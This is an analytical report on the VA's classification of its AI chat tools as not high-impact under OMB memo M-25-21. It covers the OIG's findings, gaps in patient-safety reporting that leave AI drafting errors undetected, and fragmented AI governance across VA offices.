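AI programs used to check the notes also often miss omissions. In their paper on AI judges, Fox and colleagues deleted known facts from some notes and added or altered facts in others, then asked AI models to score each flawed note against its correct version. The models gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one had been deleted, where 50% is chance. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note.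 Even so, the better of two such methods detected only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the correct ones.

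## Why the chat tools were not classed as high-impact AI

Clinicians miss some of the errors in AI drafts, so a hospital system needs safeguards that do not rely on clinicians to catch them. Federal rules require several such safeguards, including testing before use and monitoring afterwards, but only for AI that an agency has classed as "high-impact". VA gave this classification to Ambient AI Scribe, which drafts a note from a recording of the visit. VA did not give it to VA GPT or Copilot Chat, although clinicians were using them to draft the same kind of note.

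### The definition of high-impact AI

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) set the current rules for AI in federal agencies. The memorandum, numbered M-25-21, is by Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. It replaced a March 2024 memorandum that classed riskier uses as "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting". The day after M-25-21 was published, Charles Worthington emailed VA colleagues that the new version kept many of the old requirements "but slimmed down", according to records published online by the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties organisation.

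Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on human health and safety or any of five other areas. Medical notes can clearly have such an effect, because a wrong drug list can lead to the wrong treatment. It is harder to say whether the AI's output is a principal basis for anyone's decision. M-25-21 does not define the term, but it uses "a" rather than "the", so a decision can presumably have more than one principal basis.

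A use of AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight of the decision. But according to a footnote, AI can be used in a high-impact field without being high-impact itself, if its output is not a principal basis for the decision.

The memorandum also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. The health care category covers:

- what medical devices do that bears on a patient's care
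- diagnosing patients, assessing their risks and treating them
- deciding how public insurance distributes care
- controlling the costs of health insurance, and underwriting it

Writing notes and summarising files are not on the list. They could still fall under diagnosis or treatment if a clinician relied on the text to diagnose or treat someone. But listed uses are presumed high-impact only when the AI serves as a principal basis for a decision, so the list does not settle whether the chat tools qualify.

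An agency can decide that a use in one of these categories is not high-impact. An official must then notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the decision and the reasons for it. The chief AI officer can revisit the decision at any time.

An agency can also keep the high-impact label but waive one or more safeguards. Only the chief AI officer can grant a waiver, after a risk assessment of the particular system and its context. The officer must conclude in writing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer has certified them, people can opt out where possible, and the agency applies the safeguards where practicable.

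Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document the safeguards for their high-impact uses. After that they had to stop any use that did not comply. The OIG's inspectors finished their interviews two months before the deadline, so the safeguards would not have been overdue then even if VA had classed clinical use of the chat tools as high-impact. But by the time the report came out in June, VA would have had to add the safeguards, waive them or stop the use.

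### The seven minimum practices

For each high-impact use, an agency must do the following:

1. Test the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, and plan how to reduce the risks. An agency without access to the underlying model can send it queries and examine the answers, so VA could test Copilot Chat without seeing Microsoft's code.
2. Complete an impact assessment. It covers the AI's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its potential effects, its costs and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review it, and a named person must sign to accept the risk.
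3. Monitor the AI in use, through tests and periodic human review, for unexpected problems and changes in how people use it. Where possible, the agency should make the results traceable.
4. Train and assess the people who operate the AI. The training must be specific to the system and how they use it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm.
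6. Give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate, and use it in decisions about the AI.

For the chat tools, the first and third practices, testing and monitoring, would probably matter most. Testing common prompts might expose one that produces many serious errors, as Asgari and colleagues found with one of theirs, and monitoring might catch a prompt that works on short visits but fails on long files. But M-25-21 sets no maximum error rate and lets each agency judge how much testing is enough, so a tool could go through all seven practices and still make frequent mistakes.

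The VA Office of Inspector General wrote that VA's classification "precluded" these measures for the chat tools. This is too strong, because the high-impact label would have made the seven practices compulsory, but nothing in M-25-21 stopped VA from adopting them without it. Vought also told agencies to develop a generative AI policy with adequate safeguards and oversight within 270 days, by the end of December 2025, and he did not limit that instruction to high-impact uses.

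### How VA classified its AI

Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. VA's 2025 inventory has 367 entries, and VA classed 215 of them as high-impact and 152 as not high-impact, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*. MeriTalk reported that VA had deployed 138 of the 367, was piloting 21, was still developing or acquiring 136, and had retired 72.

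VA does not generally avoid the high-impact label. Government Executive (2026) reported 445 high-impact uses across the government, so VA had about half. VA had also reported most of the government's riskier uses under the previous rules, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025). A VA spokesperson explained that a large proportion of the department's AI uses were devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration. The Department of Health and Human Services identified only four of the 271 uses it reported for 2024 as affecting safety or rights.

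Some of the systems VA listed as high-impact resemble the chat tools. *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems* (Oliverio, 2026, Military Times) describes two of them. One is the chatbot on VA's public website, which helps veterans find information and get support. The other uses a veteran's records to fill in answers on toxic exposure forms, which a claims processor then completes. VA evidently accepted that a tool that writes part of a document can be high-impact even when an employee finishes it.

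The inventory presents VA GPT as a tool for administrative tasks. It lists Copilot Chat with other commercial products, such as Grammarly, that more than 50,000 staff use for support tasks like drafting documents and summarising reports. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) allows agencies to report such common uses collectively, including writing first drafts and summarising long reports. This supports VA's view that the chat tools are ordinary office software. But agencies must still list any high-impact use individually, and errors in a hospital discharge summary can injure someone.

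The inventory also has a class for uses that an agency presumed to be high-impact but then determined were not. Agencies across the government put 110 uses in this class, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, but VA put none. VA therefore did not list the clinical use of its chat tools as a presumed high-impact use that it had examined and ruled out. Its officials may have believed that drafting notes fell outside the presumed categories, or they may never have considered clinical use separately from office work. The description of VA GPT as an administrative tool fits the second explanation better.

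### Ambient AI Scribe

The scribe records an appointment with the veteran's permission, transcribes the conversation and picks out the medical information for the note, according to *VA Doctors Can Finally Look You in the Eye* (2025). VA has tested products from two companies, Knowtex and Abridge. VA classed the scribe as rights- and safety-impacting in 2024, before the pilot began, and as high-impact in 2025.

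The OIG reported that VA's safeguards for the scribe follow the seven minimum practices. *How the country's largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed* (2026), a sponsored article in Becker's Hospital Review, gives more detail about two of them. Clinicians can rate or comment on each note, and Abridge and VA staff use this feedback to adjust how the system writes. A national VA team also audits a sample of notes. This account comes from Abridge's manager for its VA work. He said his company always ranked first for quality, but he gave no error rates.

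Outsiders have little information to help them check such claims. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who contributed to the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that VA's 2025 inventory had less detail about risk management than the 2024 version. She said VA might be taking the same care as before, but the missing information made her less confident that it was.

The pilot began in October 2025 at 10 medical centers, and the published results are limited. ExecutiveBiz's *Rise8, Thoughtworks Secure VA Contract to Support Ambient Scribe AI Rollout* reports strong approval from clinicians and veterans, and less documentation work, but it gives no figures for these benefits and its source is Rise8, a company that VA hired to expand the scribe. VA's *Transforming care through conversation* cites figures from health care outside VA, including two minutes of note-taking saved per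 appointment.

A larger study, published in JAMA, found a smaller time saving. Pennic (2026) reports that it compared clinicians at five academic health systems, including 1,809 who had adopted scribes. Adoption was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, or one minute per half-hour appointment.

VA expanded the scribe quickly without published results. Rise8 and its partner were to take it from 10 medical centers to more than 130, and Abridge alone expected to record its 400,000th VA visit in late June 2026. In September, *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* (Robles, 2026) reported that VA was seeking a department-wide contract. Eight days later, *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract* (Pennic, 2026) reported that Abridge was one of the contract's vendors and was already working in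 more than 75 medical centers. The contract is capped at $775.72 million for all vendors over five years, and individual medical centers and regional networks decide what to order.

The high-impact label did not stop the scribe from spreading. The head of VA's Milwaukee medical center said at the June panel that a year earlier he had been "somewhat terrified" that VA would adopt such technology too slowly. Safeguards may still be harder to apply to the chat tools, which have no single clinical purpose to test.

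| | Ambient AI Scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | Recording of a visit | Whatever the clinician pastes in, such as a transcript or old notes |
| Instructions | The vendor tunes them, with feedback from VA | The clinician writes or borrows a prompt |
| Clinical output | Mainly visit notes | Visit notes, summaries and answers to questions |
| Review of the draft | Clinician | Clinician |
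| VA's classification | High-impact | Not high-impact |
| Safeguards beyond the clinician's review | Testing, monitoring and audits of sampled notes | General training and tips, with no formal tracking of errors |

The biggest difference between the scribes and the chat tools is the prompt. VA can test a scribe product and expect it to produce later notes in much the same way, but each clinician can give a chat tool different instructions. This makes the chat tools' errors less predictable, which is a reason to oversee them more closely.

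The scribe records patients, which raises a privacy concern that the chat tools don't. M-25-21 protects privacy, among other interests, so the recording may partly explain why VA was more careful with the scribe. But VA had classed the scribe as safety-impacting as well as rights-impacting, and a false allergy in a note is just as dangerous if a chat tool wrote it.

### The search engine argument

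VA's AI leaders told the inspectors that using a chat tool was like using a search engine, and they emphasised the user's responsibility. This view is partly reasonable, because a hospital does not test every web search a physician makes and holds her responsible for what she does with the results.

The OIG called the analogy to search engines flawed. A search engine finds links to websites, but VA GPT and Copilot Chat combine and transform their sources into new text, such as a record entry drafted from the transcript of a visit.

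The OIG is right about notes. If a physician searches the web for a drug's dose, she can see who published the page and decide whether to trust it. An AI-drafted note has no such author, and to check it properly she has to compare it with the transcript. Even if she is fully responsible for her note, she may have no way of knowing that the same prompt failed in three other clinics.

The analogy works better for general medical questions, especially now that Copilot Chat can search the web, but the program still writes its own answer and can misstate the page it found. Of the 79 clinical prompts in the OIG's sample, 73 were for notes or summaries, so the analogy fits few of the documented clinical uses.

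### Whether a draft is a "principal basis"

VA can make a better argument from the text of M-25-21. The chat tools are general-purpose, and much of their use has nothing to do with patients. Clinicians make the decisions about care, as VA's press secretary said in January. A note usually records decisions the physician has already made. If she examines a patient, decides to stop a drug and then asks VA GPT to write up the visit, her decision rests on the examination, not the draft.

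Other agencies have reasoned similarly. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies the federal inventories at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that many agencies cited the "principal basis" test when they decided that a presumed high-impact use was not high-impact. She called the definition "extremely narrow". Friedler said the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole, and that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. Both were criticising the rule, but if the definition is as narrow as Wirtschafter says, VA may have applied it correctly.

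VA also applies some checks to every AI system. According to GovCIO's *VA to Roll Out Ambient Listening Pilots at 10 Facilities*, Worthington told Congress that there was no "second set of rules" for AI and that each system needed an authority to operate before VA put veterans' data into it. But he was describing security and privacy rules, which do not cover whether a summary is accurate. His successor, Kimberly McManus, told a conference that the benefits of anything VA deploys must "dramatically outweigh the risks" and that not deploying technology is also a risk, GovCIO Media reported. Delay can do harm, for example if clinicians spend time typing that they could spend with patients. But VA cannot weigh the benefits of clinical chat use against the risks without measuring the errors.

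The argument about the physician's decision is also weaker for the next clinician. If a colleague later changes the treatment because of a mistake in the drafted note, the AI's text is a principal basis for her decision, and she may not know that AI wrote it. Vought's description of the risks of AI includes cases where it "merely informs" a decision and where the people involved do not know how much it influenced them. OMB therefore considered such influence a risk to manage, although the passage does not widen the definition of high-impact AI.

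Summaries are even harder for VA to defend. A physician who chooses a treatment after reading a one-page summary instead of a 300-page file has relied on the AI for almost everything she knows about the patient's history.

The main problem with VA's reasoning is that it classed the scribe as high-impact. The scribe's notes also record decisions that clinicians have already made, and ABC15's *VA tests AI program at Prescott clinic* reported that the pilot "does not make decisions for the doctors". If this is enough to exempt the chat tools, it should exempt the scribe too. VA could reply that it was free to go further than the rule required with the scribe, and did. It would then need a reason to be less careful with the chat tools, and the search engine analogy fits notes poorly.

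The OIG wrote that VA's approach did not acknowledge "the high-impact use of AI chat tools by VA staff", but it did not conclude that VA had broken the rule. It recommended that VHA evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards "should be adapted" for the chat tools, and VHA agreed to do so. The June report's executive summary has a stronger version of this recommendation, "evaluating AI chat tools as high impact and requiring safeguards", which Nextgov/FCW quoted.

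The OIG also cited a passage in M-25-21 about managing AI in proportion to its risks, but quoted it as referring to the risks from AI's "use", where Vought wrote "intended use". Vought's wording helps VA slightly if VA intended the chat tools only for administration. But VA was teaching clinicians to write notes with VA GPT, so clinical documentation was also an intended use.

### The inspectors' own use of Copilot Chat

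The OIG also had to decide whether its own use of AI was high-impact, because its inspectors used Copilot Chat to review evidence for the June report. They wrote in an appendix that it was not, since their teams do not use AI as "the principal basis for decision-making or actions". M-25-21 uses a broader test, "a principal basis", so the OIG judged itself by a more lenient standard than the rule sets.

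A VA physician could defend her use of Copilot Chat in almost the same words, since she also reads the output, checks it and makes the decision herself. If the inspectors' judgement is enough to keep their use out of the high-impact class, the OIG needs another reason why the physician's judgement is not enough to exclude her use.

One such reason is that mistakes have different consequences. An inspector's mistake might lead to a false finding, but VHA sees a draft of the report and can object before publication. A mistake in a medical note can affect a patient's treatment the same day. The OIG's findings can also affect patients by changing how VHA provides care, but a faulty summary can injure a patient much more directly in a clinic.

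The inspectors also worked differently, using prompts that colleagues had evaluated and citing the original documents in their report rather than the AI's text. In a clinic, the AI's text can go into the record, where later clinicians use it as a source. The inspectors' method was imperfect too, because checking each statement in Copilot Chat's output against its source would expose inventions but not a relevant passage that the tool had left out. The appendix does not explain how the team looked for omissions.

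These precautions cannot be the reason the OIG is exempt under M-25-21, because the definition of high-impact AI depends on what the output is for, not on how carefully people check it. But they show that an organisation can put sensible controls on Copilot Chat without classing it as high-impact or banning it. Unlike the inspectors, who had months to work on their report, a physician may have minutes between patients, so someone else would need to test the prompts for VA's clinicians.

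### Classifying tools or uses

M-25-21 applies to uses of AI, and OMB's reporting guidance defines a use case as a "specific scenario", so the same tool can be high-impact in one use and not in another. VA GPT is ordinary office software when a manager uses it to draft a meeting agenda, but it may be high-impact when a cardiologist uses it to summarise a patient's history. An inventory entry that describes VA GPT as an administrative tool covers the first use but leaves out the second.

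This largely answers VA's point that the chat tools are general-purpose. VA could protect medical notes without assessing the risks of every email. It also would not have to assess all 79 clinical prompts separately, because Vought told agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. Three entries might be enough, one each for drafting notes, summarising records and answering clinical questions.

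VA would also have to reassess a tool when its use changes. M-25-21 counts a significant change in the context or intended purpose of AI as a "significant modification" if it makes earlier evaluations misleading. An administrative chat tool arguably changes in this way when clinicians start using it for patient care, even if the software stays the same.

Classifying chat tools by use is fairer but harder to enforce. The tools accept almost any text, so a physician allowed to use one for office work can easily paste in a transcript. VA could instead class the whole tool as high-impact, but this would impose clinical safeguards on tens of thousands of staff, including many who never write about patients.

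As a middle course, VA could keep the general tool for office work and give clinicians a separate version with tested prompts and a simple way to report errors. VA already has a similar tool for visit notes, Ambient AI Scribe, which could replace many of the note-writing prompts as it spreads. But clinicians may still use the chat tools to summarize a long file or answer a medical question.

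## Why safety reports could not show AI errors

Because VA did not apply its high-impact safeguards to the chat tools, VHA relied on its ordinary system for reporting medical errors to learn about the tools' mistakes. That system suits events that staff can see, such as a fall or a wrong dose. A line missing from an AI-written summary is much harder to notice, and even if the omission causes a patient to have a bad reaction, nothing in the record connects the reaction to a chat tool.

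### From a report to a change in practice

VHA staff report errors in the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, an online database that VHA shares with the military. Military hospitals began using it in 2011, according to Navy Medicine's *High Reliability Newsletter* (2026), and VHA followed in 2018. Anyone in either health system with a government identity card can file a report, as the Defense Health Agency (2024), which runs the military's hospitals, explained. In VHA, a report then leads to action roughly as follows:

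1. A staff member describes what happened. The report can concern an event that affected a patient or a close call, which someone caught in time or which did no harm by luck.
2. The hospital's patient safety manager accepts or rejects the report, assigns it to a category and has someone investigate. The manager should finish this within 14 days.
3. The manager scores the event by its severity and how likely it is to happen again.
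4. If the score is high enough, the hospital carries out a root cause analysis.
5. The hospital changes its practice. If other hospitals could benefit, the National Center for Patient Safety shares the findings across the country without names or locations.

A root cause analysis is a review in which a team from several professions works out what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. According to the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Root Cause Analysis* page, the team keeps asking "why" at each level of cause and effect, and looks for faults in systems instead of people to blame. If a nurse gave the wrong drug, the team might find that two drugs had similar labels, and then that the pharmacy kept them on the same shelf. Moving one of them would help keep other nurses from making the same mistake.

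Close calls are especially useful because a hospital can learn from them before anyone is hurt. They may be up to 300 times more common than events that harm a patient, according to the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In one Texas intensive care unit, they made up 139 of the 170 reports in fiscal year 2024.

The last step had weaknesses before chat tools arrived. VA OIG's *Review of Veterans Health Administration's Multi-Tiered Patient Safety Program* (2023) found that the center's quarterly reports to hospitals counted events but did not analyse what anyone had done about them. Of the 184 patient safety managers who answered a survey, 18 did not receive the reports. So even if staff had reported an AI error and categorised it correctly, the quarterly reports might only have counted it.

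### How a dropped allergy disappears

In a hypothetical case, a hospital physician asks Copilot Chat to summarise a patient's long file before she sends him home. A note from 2009 describes his allergic reaction to penicillin, but nobody entered it in the record's allergy list, so the software that checks new prescriptions cannot warn about it. The summary leaves out the allergy, and the physician doesn't notice before copying the summary into his record. A month later, a second physician at a clinic relies on the summary and prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The patient breaks out in hives.

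Quite possibly nobody notices an error. The clinic physician sees a man with no known allergies react to amoxicillin, which looks like a new allergy. She correctly stops the drug, treats the hives and adds penicillin to his allergy list, and she sees no error to report.

Even if a clinic nurse found the 2009 note and realised that the summary was wrong, she might not report it. Finch, Mason and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Culture Change and Safety on the Journey to Zero Harm*, describe a 2023 staff survey at VA's Central Texas system that found doubts about whether reporting worked, confusion about what happened afterwards, and too little training and feedback. A close call is even easier to leave unreported. If the hospital physician had spotted the missing allergy, she could have added it within seconds, while a report would have taken far longer.

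If the nurse does file a report, she probably won't mention AI, because the summary has a physician's name on it. She may suspect that a chat tool wrote it, but the Central Texas training cards tell staff to enter relevant facts and avoid assumptions. The Department of Defense's *JPSR User Guide* (2018), which covers the military's side of the shared system, also tells staff to describe "ONLY FACTS and not opinions". This advice is sensible for most events, but here it discourages the nurse from recording the one clue to the cause. The military's form does have a separate, optional box for the reporter's opinion of the cause.

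The patient safety manager then has to categorise the event, and would most naturally group a drug reaction with other drug reactions. The military defines the main event types "based on what the patient experienced". The center's AI lead told the VA Office of Inspector General that a VHA manager might likewise choose a category based on the patient's outcome and not identify the role of generative AI. "We don't have the best answer yet," the AI lead said. Filing by outcome helps a hospital track how many patients react to drugs, whatever the reason. But the manager also needs a way to record the cause, and the system's list of causes did not include AI.

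Managers also categorise events differently. VA OIG's *Deficiencies in the Patient Safety Program* (2023) found that a former manager at the VA hospital in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, had put similar events in different categories and left about 160 reports unfinished after the deadline. Tuscaloosa may have been unusually bad, but even careful managers would probably disagree about how to categorise an error in a summary.

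The score for the event will probably be too low as well. Hives are rarely dangerous, and the error looks like one physician's slip. If the real cause is a popular prompt that tends to drop old allergies, the same error could happen again in any VA hospital, but the manager has no reason to think so. When medication events don't need their own root cause analysis, VHA hospitals review them in groups, and a team with dozens of cases is less likely to ask how somebody wrote a particular summary.

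A severe reaction would lead to a root cause analysis. The VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Triage Questions*, which guide the analysis, include one about whether the existing documentation gave a clear picture of the patient's care. The team would answer no and examine the discharge summary. But the record does not label the summary as AI-drafted, so the team would learn that AI had drafted it only if they asked the hospital physician and she remembered. Otherwise they might conclude that she overlooked the allergy because she was busy and recommend better training on discharge summaries, while she and her colleagues would keep using the same prompt.

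### The search that found nothing

The VA Office of Inspector General searched the reporting system for any mention of AI and found none, although the system receives about 180,000 submissions a year. The June report does not give the search terms or the period covered. A search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" might miss a submission that mentions only "Copilot" or "the scribe".

If the search was thorough, the result is better evidence about the reporting than about the tools, because it seems unlikely that none of the 138 AI uses VA had deployed had ever been involved in a close call worth reporting. The lack of an AI category does not fully explain the result, since staff could have mentioned AI in their descriptions.

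The number of reports that mention AI depends on three things:

expected reports = errors × share that staff report × share of those reports that mention AI

The table uses assumed numbers, because nobody has measured any of the three at VA. The last column is the chance that a search finds nothing, if the reports are independent.

| AI errors in patients' records in a year | Share reported | Share of reports that mention AI | Expected reports that mention AI | Chance of finding none |
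|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 5% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 5% | 10 | Under 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 0.5% | 1 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.25 | 78% |

A search of safety reports that finds no AI errors is therefore about as likely with 10,000 errors and poor reporting as with 100 errors and somewhat better reporting. It would rule out 10,000 errors only if staff were fairly good at both reporting errors and mentioning AI in the reports.

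VHA could not tell from its safety reports whether chat tools had harmed many patients, a few or none. A search that found nothing is not evidence of hidden injuries either, because clinicians may have corrected nearly all the serious mistakes, and many of the rest may never have affected anyone's treatment.

A rise in reports could reflect better reporting rather than more danger. Finch and colleagues tested short training sessions on reporting in the Texas intensive care unit. Reports of events that affected patients rose from 19 in fiscal year 2023 to 31 in 2024, when most of the training took place, but cases of moderate harm fell from four to two. These numbers are small, but staff who know more about reporting may well report more. *Beyond the report*, a March 2026 study of a maternity service, also warns against treating incident reports as neutral records, because culture, system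 design and staff's sense of risk all affect what people write. If VHA teaches its staff to report AI errors, the count should rise at first even if the tools are improving.

### The missing category

The National Center for Patient Safety had seen part of this problem before the VA Office of Inspector General (OIG) published its warning. The center's AI lead told the OIG that the center had asked the Defense Health Agency in 2025 to add AI to the system's drop-down list of causes. The agencies reached no formal decision on tracking AI, and the OIG did not report why.

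VHA needed the agency's cooperation because it shares the system with the military. Sharing lets them compare their safety data in one place, as the Defense Health Agency's *Joint Patient Safety Reporting* (2025) fact sheet explains. But sharing also meant that VHA could not add an option to the list on its own when its clinicians started using a new kind of tool.

The military had already made a similar change to the reporting system when its hospitals were moving to a new electronic health record. It added a question about whether an event was related to electronic records, according to the Department of Defense guide. Anyone who answers yes must then choose the record system from a list. An equivalent question about AI, followed by a list of tools, would let analysts find every report that involved VA GPT. The center has since planned an AI category for a forthcoming update.

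VHA could also have looked for AI errors without a new category. *VHA Response to the COVID-19 Crisis* (2022) describes how the center organised teams during the pandemic to review safety reports for problems related to COVID-19. Reviewers could do the same for AI, but it would be harder because a nurse who reads a faulty summary may not know that AI wrote it, whereas staff usually knew when COVID-19 had affected a patient's care.

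### What outside guidance recommends

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits VHA's hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published advice that covers this gap. CHAI develops good practice for medical AI with hospitals and technology companies. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* advises hospitals to treat AI errors like other patient safety events, record them in their existing systems and consider updating the kinds of incident they track. It also recommends that hospitals send reports, without identifying details, to an independent organisation that can find patterns across many hospitals, but VHA's system contained no reports of AI errors to send.

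The guidance is voluntary, and CHAI (2025) presented it as a first instalment on 17 September, less than a month before the OIG opened its review, so VA had little time to act on it. It also partly supports VA on monitoring, because it recommends frequent checks for tools that inform or drive clinical decisions but only periodic ones for tools that help with documentation. Under that distinction, a chat tool that drafts notes might need only periodic checks, but one that summarises a file for a physician choosing a treatment needs frequent ones.

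The eight federal SAFER guides to electronic health record safety put more weight on testing. According to the VA Office of Inspector General, the 2025 edition calls for "real-world testing and monitoring with local data" and for AI experts, such as data scientists, on oversight committees. Testing is much better than incident reports at finding this kind of error, because reviewers who compare a summary with its source can find a missing allergy that no clinician noticed.

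### What it would take to detect AI errors

Adding an AI category is probably the cheapest improvement, though VHA and the Defense Health Agency would have to agree on a definition, change the software and train staff. They would also have to decide how much to ask. *From model failure to system harm*, a September 2026 paper, proposes that reports on AI incidents include the product and version, the input, the output, what the user did with it and what happened next. All of this would help an investigator, but a busy nurse won't know most of it and may give up on a long form. It would be more realistic to ask the nurse one yes-or-no question, with an "unsure" option, and have the patient safety manager fill in the details later.

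A category only helps if someone recognises that AI was involved, which a label on AI-drafted text would show. With a label, the team in the invented example would have seen at once that a chat tool wrote the summary. Labels would also let VHA find the records to recheck if it discovered that an update had made Copilot Chat worse at summaries. It currently cannot do this. Clinicians copy text from the chat tool into the record themselves, so VA would have to rely on them to add the label or change its software to add it automatically. It would also need a rule for drafts that the clinician has mostly rewritten. If half of all notes carry labels, readers may stop paying attention to them.

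Labels would not show how the mistake happened. The 2009 note might not have been among the documents the physician uploaded, the tool might have left the allergy out, or the physician might have deleted it by accident. Investigators need the prompt, the source documents and the original draft to tell which happened. Text takes up little storage, so the main drawback of keeping these records is the risk to privacy. VA would have to protect another copy of sensitive medical information and limit who could read it. Some clinicians might also feel watched and move to outside tools, which would be worse for privacy and safety.

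VHA would also need to count clinical uses. Ten reported errors would be alarming if clinicians had made 1,000 summaries, but much less so if they had made a million. The problem extends well beyond VA. According to *From model failure to system harm*, studies of AI products already in use show that event counts lack reliable data on how often people used the product and often cannot separate the AI's contribution from other causes. VA could ask clinicians to mark their clinical uses, or have software sort the prompts, which would mean more monitoring of staff. A separate clinical version of the tool would make the count almost automatic.

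Not every correction belongs in the reporting system. If clinicians made a million AI drafts a year and 5.3% contained a potentially serious error, as in the study at the University of California, Davis, there would be 53,000 errors to report. This would increase the system's workload by almost 30%, mostly with mistakes that a physician had already fixed. A button in the chat tool, like the one that lets clinicians rate notes from Ambient AI Scribe, would be a better way to report those. Patient safety managers could then concentrate on errors that got into the record or recurred.

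VHA could also ask clinicians about AI errors. Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues (2026) surveyed physicians across Switzerland about incidents linked to electronic records in *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, because clinicians' experiences can reveal risks that otherwise go unnoticed. A similar survey at VA would be quick and cheap, but it would miss errors that nobody had noticed.

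To find the errors that safety reports miss, VHA would have to check a random sample of AI drafts against their sources. At the Davis rate, 500 drafts would contain about 26 potentially serious errors, enough to estimate roughly how common they are and perhaps get some idea of which prompts cause them. If each check took 15 minutes, the sample would take 125 hours, or about three weeks of one clinician's time. Reviewers could then check the signed notes to see how many of the errors the clinicians had caught.

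## Who was responsible for the risk

Several VA offices each held part of the authority to order such a sample and act on the results. The OIG found no formal process for these offices to manage the chat tools' clinical risks together.

### The offices and their powers

The table shows the arrangement in 2025, before VA began to change it in response to the OIG.

| Office | Location in VA | Role | Limits |
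|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Institute | VHA's Digital Health Office | Supported AI in health care with training and advice | Three staff, and no formal approval of local AI projects |
| Chief AI Officer team | Office of Information and Technology, outside VHA | Led AI for the whole department, including its inventory of AI uses | No formal approval of local AI projects |
| National Center for Patient Safety | VHA | Oversaw patient safety programs | No part in introducing the chat tools for clinical use |
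| VHA IT Committee | VHA | Made recommendations on IT strategy to three senior VHA bodies | Advisory |
| Program offices and hospitals | VHA | Could develop or buy AI themselves | No control over tools that VA provided nationally |

VHA's program offices and hospitals could consult the two AI teams about their own projects but did not need formal approval, according to the VA Office of Inspector General. They still needed VA's security and privacy clearance for any new system. Under its October 2025 strategy, VA also planned for hospitals to register their AI pilots centrally and report the outcomes. This freedom is useful because a hospital knows its own patients and can try a tool on a small scale. But the chat tools were national, and a hospital that found a fault in VA GPT could not fix it.

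The AI teams were very small for the amount of AI they supported. VHA had 253 of the 367 AI uses in VA's inventory, and 68% of VHA's uses were high-impact, U.S. Medicine reported. That is about 172 high-impact uses, or 57 for each member of the National AI Institute. The Chief AI Officer team shared the work, but VA's strategy called for it to have only 10 or more AI experts. Charles Worthington wrote in April 2025 that VA had "very few AI experts", according to *Seeking your concurrence on AI message to agency AI leaders* (Worthington, 2025), a collection of internal emails published by the ACLU. He had a reason to stress the shortage, because he was asking another agency to let him keep a staff member. But the OIG also described both teams as small, while praising their dedication and expertise.

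### How the informal collaboration worked

The institute's acting director worked in VHA's Digital Health Office. Worthington was both chief technology officer and chief AI officer in the Office of Information and Technology, which serves the whole department. The OIG wrote that the two coordinated VA's AI work for health care "without a formalized governance relationship".

For example, emails show that in January 2025 the acting director proposed changes to VA's public web page on AI and asked Worthington and a colleague whether they approved or whether more senior leaders had to. That process is sensible for updating a web page, but for a tool that drafts medical notes it leaves unclear who must test the tool, who can suspend it and who must be told about its errors.

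If a physician's prompt kept leaving out old allergies, she could post a message on the Chief AI Officer team's feedback site for VA GPT, and somebody might well help her. But VHA had no formal process for passing her message to the National Center for Patient Safety, which could alert other hospitals. Those hospitals would hear about the prompt only if the right people happened to talk to each other.

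VA did have a more formal body on paper, an AI Governance Council. Worthington wrote in February 2025 that VA had chartered it the year before, as White House policy then required, and that the charter would need updating once the policy changed. Its members were VA's AI leaders, and staff expected it to meet every two months. Yet VA's October strategy listed creating a formal collaboration "through an AI governance council or similar mechanism" as a future step. The council may have lapsed by then, or VA may have considered it too weak. The OIG did not mention the council in either document.

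### The missing patient safety staff

The AI lead at the National Center for Patient Safety told the VA Office of Inspector General that "patient safety should be involved … even for awareness", but described only one meeting about AI with the Digital Health Office. The AI lead also made "reach out attempts", but these did not lead to a joint working group.

The OIG did not report when these attempts took place or how the Digital Health Office explained them. The office's staff may have declined to cooperate or been too busy. Either way, the people who knew the chat tools were not working with experts in investigating medical errors.

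This was easy to overlook because the informal arrangement did not guarantee the center a role. The passage the OIG quoted from VHA's patient safety directive does not mention AI, so the AI teams could have seen a chat tool as an IT project rather than a matter for the center.

Including the center would have taken little effort. Before clinicians began using the tools, its staff could have asked how clinicians should report a mistake, and they might have discovered much earlier that the reporting system had no category for AI.

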